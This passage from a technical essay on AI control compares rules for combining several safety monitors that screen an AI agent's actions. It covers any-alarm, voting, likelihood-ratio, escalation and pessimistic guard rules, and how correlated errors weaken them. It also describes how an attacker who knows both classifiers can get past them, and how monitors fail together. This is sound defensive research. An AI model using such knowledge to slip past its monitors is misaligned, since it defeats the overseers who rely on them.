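Most of these methods act only on the weights, which don't determine how much the models' errors overlap. For example, two monitors with half the weight each can still miss exactly the same attacks. The last column of the table shows which methods account for this overlap, though even those can only choose among the models available.

| Method | What it protects | Main cost | When weight still concentrates | Allows for shared errors? |
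|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Models that improve the mixture | Unstable on short records | No mixture beats the best model | Yes |
| Online stacking | The same, as outcomes arrive | Sensitive to the learning rate | No mixture beats the best model | Yes |
| Hybrid | Access to both kinds of pool | At most 0.7 nats more than either pool | The Bayesian pool scores better | Partly |
| Lower learning rate | Weaker models, for longer | Slower learning | The record is long | No |
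| Soft-Bayes | Models that make one very bad forecast | Slow learning in large pools | No mixture beats the best model | Yes |
| Resampled Bayesian weights | Models whose ranking is uncertain | About 100 recalculations | One model has a clear lead | No |
| Floor or fixed share | A neglected model's ability to recover | About 0.01 nats per item for two models and a 1% floor | The leader can still reach 99% | No |
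| Cap | A minimum effective number of models | Up to −ln c nats per item | Near-copies share the weight | No |
| Shrinkage or penalty | Models with noisy records | Bias when one model is much better | The pull is weak or fades | Only when added to stacking |
| Greedy selection | Models that add information | Many labelled examples | The combining rule favours one model | Yes |
| Family weights | Models outside a large family | Underuse of a strong family | Families overlap unnoticed | Partly |

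## Which decision rules let a single dissenting monitor raise an alarm?

The methods so far all produce one combined probability. A forecaster needs one because different people will use it for different decisions. A monitoring system only has to choose between a few actions, such as allowing a command, blocking it or asking a person, and it can base that choice on the monitors' separate verdicts. It can then act on an alarm from a single monitor when the others raise none, even if that monitor has been given little weight.

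### Counting alarms

Engineers who combine signals from many sensors often just count alarms. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes three such rules. The OR rule, here called any-alarm, raises an alarm if at least one sensor does, the AND rule if all of them do, and the k-out-of-n rule if at least k of the n sensors do.

Suppose three independent monitors each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless actions. Any-alarm then misses 0.1% of attacks, as calculated earlier. It flags a harmless action unless all three monitors are silent, so it flags 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of them. For the weighted averages in the table, an alarm counts as 1, silence as 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

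| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 1% |
| Any-alarm | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |
| Weighted average (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 10% | 1% |
| Weighted average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.9% | 1.01% |

With the first set of weights, the leading monitor alone decides whether to raise the alarm. With the second, it can still raise the alarm by itself, but the other two can also raise it together.

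In a million actions that include 100 attacks, the any-alarm rule catches about 2.7 more attacks than the two-of-three rule and raises about 29,400 more false alarms, or nearly 11,000 for each extra attack caught.

*ReAP* (2026) reports counts for two monitors that watch robots controlled by the AI models OpenVLA and π0. One monitor detects failures and the other predicts them.

| Robot model | Rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
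|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Either monitor | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| OpenVLA | Both monitors | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| π0 | Either monitor | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| π0 | Both monitors | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

Neither monitor caught 13 of the OpenVLA failures and 9 of the π0 failures. If their misses had been independent, we would expect both to miss about 7 and 4.

The any-alarm rule also needs a policy for a monitor that returns nothing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens (word fragments) per reply. None returned a valid safety score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If software reads an empty reply as a default low score, the failed monitor raises no alarm, so a missing score should count as a fault.

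### Sharing a false-alarm budget

Comparing the rules at different false-alarm rates favours the any-alarm rule when counting misses. A fairer comparison sets the monitors' thresholds so that every rule has the same total false-alarm rate, say 1%. Leong gives two standard formulas for detectors that run in parallel. The Šidák formula allows each of three independent monitors a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/3), or 0.334%. The Bonferroni formula divides the 1% by three, which gives each monitor 0.333% and keeps the total at or below 1% even if the false alarms are correlated.

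Stricter thresholds cause more misses, and the number depends on why the monitors miss attacks. In one case, each monitor's scores follow a bell curve, centred 3.6 standard deviations higher for attacks than for harmless actions, so most missed attacks fall just short of the threshold. In the other, each monitor has a blind spot, scoring a random tenth of attacks like harmless actions and the rest 6 standard deviations higher. In both cases, a single monitor misses about 10% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

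| Rule, with 1% false alarms in total | Misses, narrow failures | Misses, separate blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% |
| Any-alarm | 0.63% | 0.10% |
| Two-of-three | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| Average of the scores | 0.004% | 0.44% |

Averaging is far better when each monitor only narrowly misses an attack, because it combines three signals that are each slightly too weak to raise an alarm alone. The any-alarm rule is best when monitors have separate blind spots, because averaging dilutes the one clear signal. A developer can tell which case is closer from the scores that monitors gave to known attacks they missed. Scores just below the threshold favour averaging, and scores typical of harmless actions favour the any-alarm rule.

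Instead of relying on either formula, the developer can run all the monitors on the same harmless traffic and tighten their thresholds until the monitors together flag only 1% of it. This accounts for overlapping false alarms and requires no examples of attacks. The combined rate may not hold for other traffic, though. In Leong's tests, one detector's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic until it was recalibrated. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions and found that this rate did not carry over to other harmless text.

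### Correlated verdicts

Any-alarm misses every attack that all the monitors miss, and this happens more often when the monitors share weaknesses. Suppose the three monitors give the same verdict on 60% of actions, because they react to the same features, and independent verdicts on the rest, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. With the original thresholds, any-alarm misses 6.0% of attacks and flags 1.8% of harmless actions, while two-of-three misses 7.1% of attacks and flags 0.6% of harmless actions.

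Correlation between the monitors has removed most of the protection under both rules. It has also reduced the false alarm rate of the any-alarm rule, because several monitors often raise the same false alarm.

The results change greatly if the correlation stays the same but no monitor ever misses an attack alone. The any-alarm rule can then miss as few as 2.8% of attacks, while the two-of-three rule misses 13.6%, more than a single monitor would.

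### The likelihood-ratio rule

If the monitors' joint behaviour is known, there is a best rule. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given false-alarm rate, the most attacks are caught by a rule based on the ratio

P(verdicts | attack) / P(verdicts | harmless action)

The alarm sounds when this ratio exceeds a threshold set by the false-alarm budget. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) applies the result to sensors that output only yes or no. Three such monitors can produce 2³ = 8 patterns of verdicts. The developer adds patterns to the alarm list, highest ratio first, until the false-alarm budget is used up. Each pattern on the list catches more attacks per false alarm than any pattern left off it.

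In the example with three independent monitors, each alarm multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and each silence multiplies it by 0.1/0.99, about 0.10.

| Alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 818 |
| 3 | 729,000 |

Only the number of alarms matters here, because the monitors are equally good and independent. *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) gives k-out-of-n as the optimal rule under such assumptions. Any-alarm and two-of-three are both likelihood-ratio rules, but any-alarm has a threshold below 0.92 and two-of-three has one above it.

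A lone alarm is only 0.92 times as likely on an attack as on a harmless action. To decide whether it should count, multiply the odds of an attack before the alarm by the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. The lone alarm should count only if the result exceeds 1/0.92, or about 1.09. If one action in 10,000 is an attack, a miss has to be about 10,900 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible if the attack would delete a company's backups, but not if it would delete a test file.

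When the monitors differ, an alarm from one may be enough while an alarm from another is not. The rule also accounts for correlation, so if two monitors are copies, the second alarm adds nothing to the ratio.

### Estimating the rule from few attacks

The ratio's denominator is easy to estimate for common patterns because harmless traffic is plentiful, but its numerator depends on attacks. In the example, a lone alarm from a particular monitor occurs on 0.9% of attacks, so a record of 50 attacks has a 64% chance of containing none. The estimated ratio is then zero, and the rule treats that monitor's lone alarm as proof that the action is harmless. The record has a 25% chance of containing no lone alarm from any of the three monitors, and the estimated rule then never lets a single monitor raise an alarm. The developer would need about 330 attacks for a 95% chance of seeing one particular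 lone alarm at least once. With ten monitors, there would be 1,024 patterns to estimate.

A rule that assumes monitors are independent needs only two rates for each monitor, but it counts shared evidence more than once. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) compares rules for sensors whose detection rate is unknown. One rule estimates that rate first, while another just counts alarms. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) notes that counting needs no information about the sensors' performance.

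Using estimated correlations between judges' errors can make a decision rule worse, even with many labelled items. Kohli used the measured correlations between nine judges' errors to set their weights, on tasks with 1,000 labelled items each, many more than most developers have for attacks. On one task, this closed 20.6% of the gap between a majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. On another, it was less accurate than a majority vote.

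When there are only a few attacks to estimate from, a counting rule chosen in advance is safer than an estimated table of patterns. The developer can still use the likelihood ratio to calculate how strongly a lone alarm would indicate an attack under different assumptions.

### Escalation on disagreement

A developer can also send split verdicts to a slower model or a person. For example, the system might block an action if two or three monitors raise an alarm, send it for review if only one does, and allow it if none do. If the reviewer misses 5% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless actions sent for review, the system misses 0.24% of all attacks and blocks 0.09% of all harmless actions. Its miss rate is close to that of the any-alarm rule, but it wrongly blocks far fewer harmless actions.

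The drawback is the amount of review required. In the million actions from earlier, about 29,400 harmless actions and three attacks go to review. A person who sees so few attacks is unlikely to stay attentive, so a slower model would probably have to review the flagged actions first.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows how much referral changes the consequences of a false alarm. It tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, using 5,000 inputs, of which 1,521 were benign. A set of fixed rules caught 61% of malicious inputs and denied 6.05% of benign ones. A layered system that could also refer inputs for review denied or referred 95% of malicious inputs and 11.7% of benign ones. It denied only 1.51% of benign inputs outright, so it caused fewer false alarms than the fixed rules if only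 denials count.

### Is disagreement a useful warning?

Several recent studies find that answers are more often wrong when models disagree. In Kohli's test, the panel of nine judges was right on 90.9% of items when all nine agreed and on 63.1% when at least one dissented.

A second model can also catch errors that the first model makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to another model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this signal separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model's uncertainty scored 0.59. The models were small, and on a trivia benchmark some models' own uncertainty was the better signal.

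Disagreement between different models may be more useful than disagreement between copies of one model. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) gave five copies of a model different roles and used the size of the majority to predict whether the majority's answer was right. On questions about common misconceptions, the prediction scored 0.80. When Jiang replaced two copies with a different, weaker model, the agents disagreed less often but the score rose to 0.88.

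Leong tested whether disagreement between safety classifiers can reveal an attack. An automated attack changed harmful prompts until one classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, disagreed strongly enough to flag 37 of 49 of these prompts, and the best of the alternatives flagged 46. But when the attacker knew about the second classifier and had access to both models' internals, the attack got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. A second classifier is therefore a good defense against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but a much weaker one if the attacker does.

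### When every monitor agrees wrongly

Neither any-alarm nor escalation can help when every monitor is silent. In Jiang's study, the size of the majority scored exactly 0.5 on unanimous answers, because it was the same for all of them. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Stronger models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

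Second opinions can be least useful when the first model is confidently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) asked three language models to judge 84 cases that one judging model had confidently gotten wrong. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. Some of these may not be real errors, because human raters had also disagreed about many of the cases.

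Judges that use the same marking scheme can also make the same errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof failed if any one of three judges failed it. On 1,000 proofs, this rule failed 76 that human graders passed and passed 45 that human graders failed. Human graders gave 32 of those 45 a 4 or 5, grades that the judges' marking scheme did not allow. For a proof it rated mostly right, a judge had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 was a pass.

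Measured correlation doesn't always reveal when judges fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* changed some of the reference labels to imitate such a failure. As the share of changed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent while its majority became less reliable. Planted attacks and random checks of unflagged actions can reveal these failures because they don't depend on disagreement between judges.

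### The worst case over plausible models

Any-alarm resembles the more general cautious rule of acting on the most pessimistic model that is still plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does this. It weights many models of the world and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If a trusted mentor seems likely to do much better, or the worst case is zero for every plan, the mentor chooses instead.

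The guarantee concerns events that have never happened, such as the deletion of all a company's backups. Suppose the agent's models include a twin of the true model, like those in the earlier proof about imitation, which differs only by predicting zero reward forever once the event has happened. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the set and rules out any plan that would cause the event. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

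1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the twin's prior weight. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, while 0.99999 guarantees 99%. The proof requires that the true model is in the set and that some program in the same computational class can recognise the event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent in advance.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guard that approves or rejects an agent's actions. They give the example of a committee whose members have equally plausible theories, one of which is correct. A vote can overrule the member with the correct theory, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the correct theory's.

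Their rule decides which theories to keep with the same cut-off α as the cautious imitator described earlier. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The guard rejects an action if the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps is above a chosen limit. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and give an action harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60. The weighted average of these probabilities is about 0.03. With α = 0.01, the guard keeps all three theories and compares 0.60 with the limit. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory and compares 0.02 with the limit.

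Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a set limit caused an explosion. The guard rarely rejected an action when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, but it rejected almost everything when α was near 0. Nobody has a general method for choosing an α that is cautious enough without blocking most useful actions.

### What weight collapse does to the set

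If the weights collapse onto one model, both rules can end up relying on that model alone, and the worst case is then just its estimate. With weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 and β = 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's set contains only the first model. Under the rule of Bengio and colleagues with α = 0.01, a model that loses 0.02 nats per item to a single rival drops out after about 230 items.

This is acceptable if the pool contains the true model, because with high probability that model's weight never falls far below its starting value. But monitors are all misspecified, so the rule could drop the one that would recognise a rare attack. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set of models large enough to include almost any possible world, but no computer could do the exact calculation.

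A developer can avoid the problem by taking the highest score among all the monitors, whatever their weights. If the monitors share a threshold, this is the any-alarm rule. Keeping every monitor's weight above α also works, because any monitor that stays in the set can block an action on its own, even with 1% of the weight.

### Can the noisiest monitor take over?

An obvious objection to any-alarm is that it replaces dominance by the most confident monitor with dominance by the one that raises the most false alarms. If one of the three monitors flags 10% of harmless actions instead of 1%, the share of harmless actions that trigger an alarm rises from 2.97% to 11.8%, and that monitor is involved in 85% of the false alarms. Staff who see mostly its mistakes may start to ignore all alarms. The high refusal rate of Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined safeguards supports the objection, since one of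 the seven safeguards provided nearly all the protection.

One reply is to give each monitor its own limit on false alarms. A noisy monitor then needs a stricter threshold, so it catches fewer real problems instead of adding false alarms. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014) supports separate thresholds. It proves that under the any-alarm rule, decision makers gain nothing from hearing one another's votes, and that the best threshold for each depends on the quality of its own signal.

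In the example with narrow failures, a noisy monitor that catches 90% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate catches only about 44% when limited to a 0.334% false-alarm rate. Adding it to the two better monitors still helps slightly, reducing missed attacks from 2.3% to 1.9% with total false alarms at 1%.

A developer can also check what each monitor adds by counting the alarms that it alone raises. In the *ReAP* data for the robot model OpenVLA, the detector alone flagged 4 failures and 8 successes, while the predictor alone flagged 17 failures and 7 successes. The detector may therefore need a stricter threshold. With a second robot model, π0, however, the detector alone flagged 9 failures and only 1 success, so removing it because of the OpenVLA results would have been a mistake for π0.

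Removing a monitor because it has never caught an attack the others missed is risky when attacks are rare, since the kind of attack it was included to catch may not have occurred yet. If the alarms it raises alone are too unreliable to justify blocking an action, they can still trigger a review.
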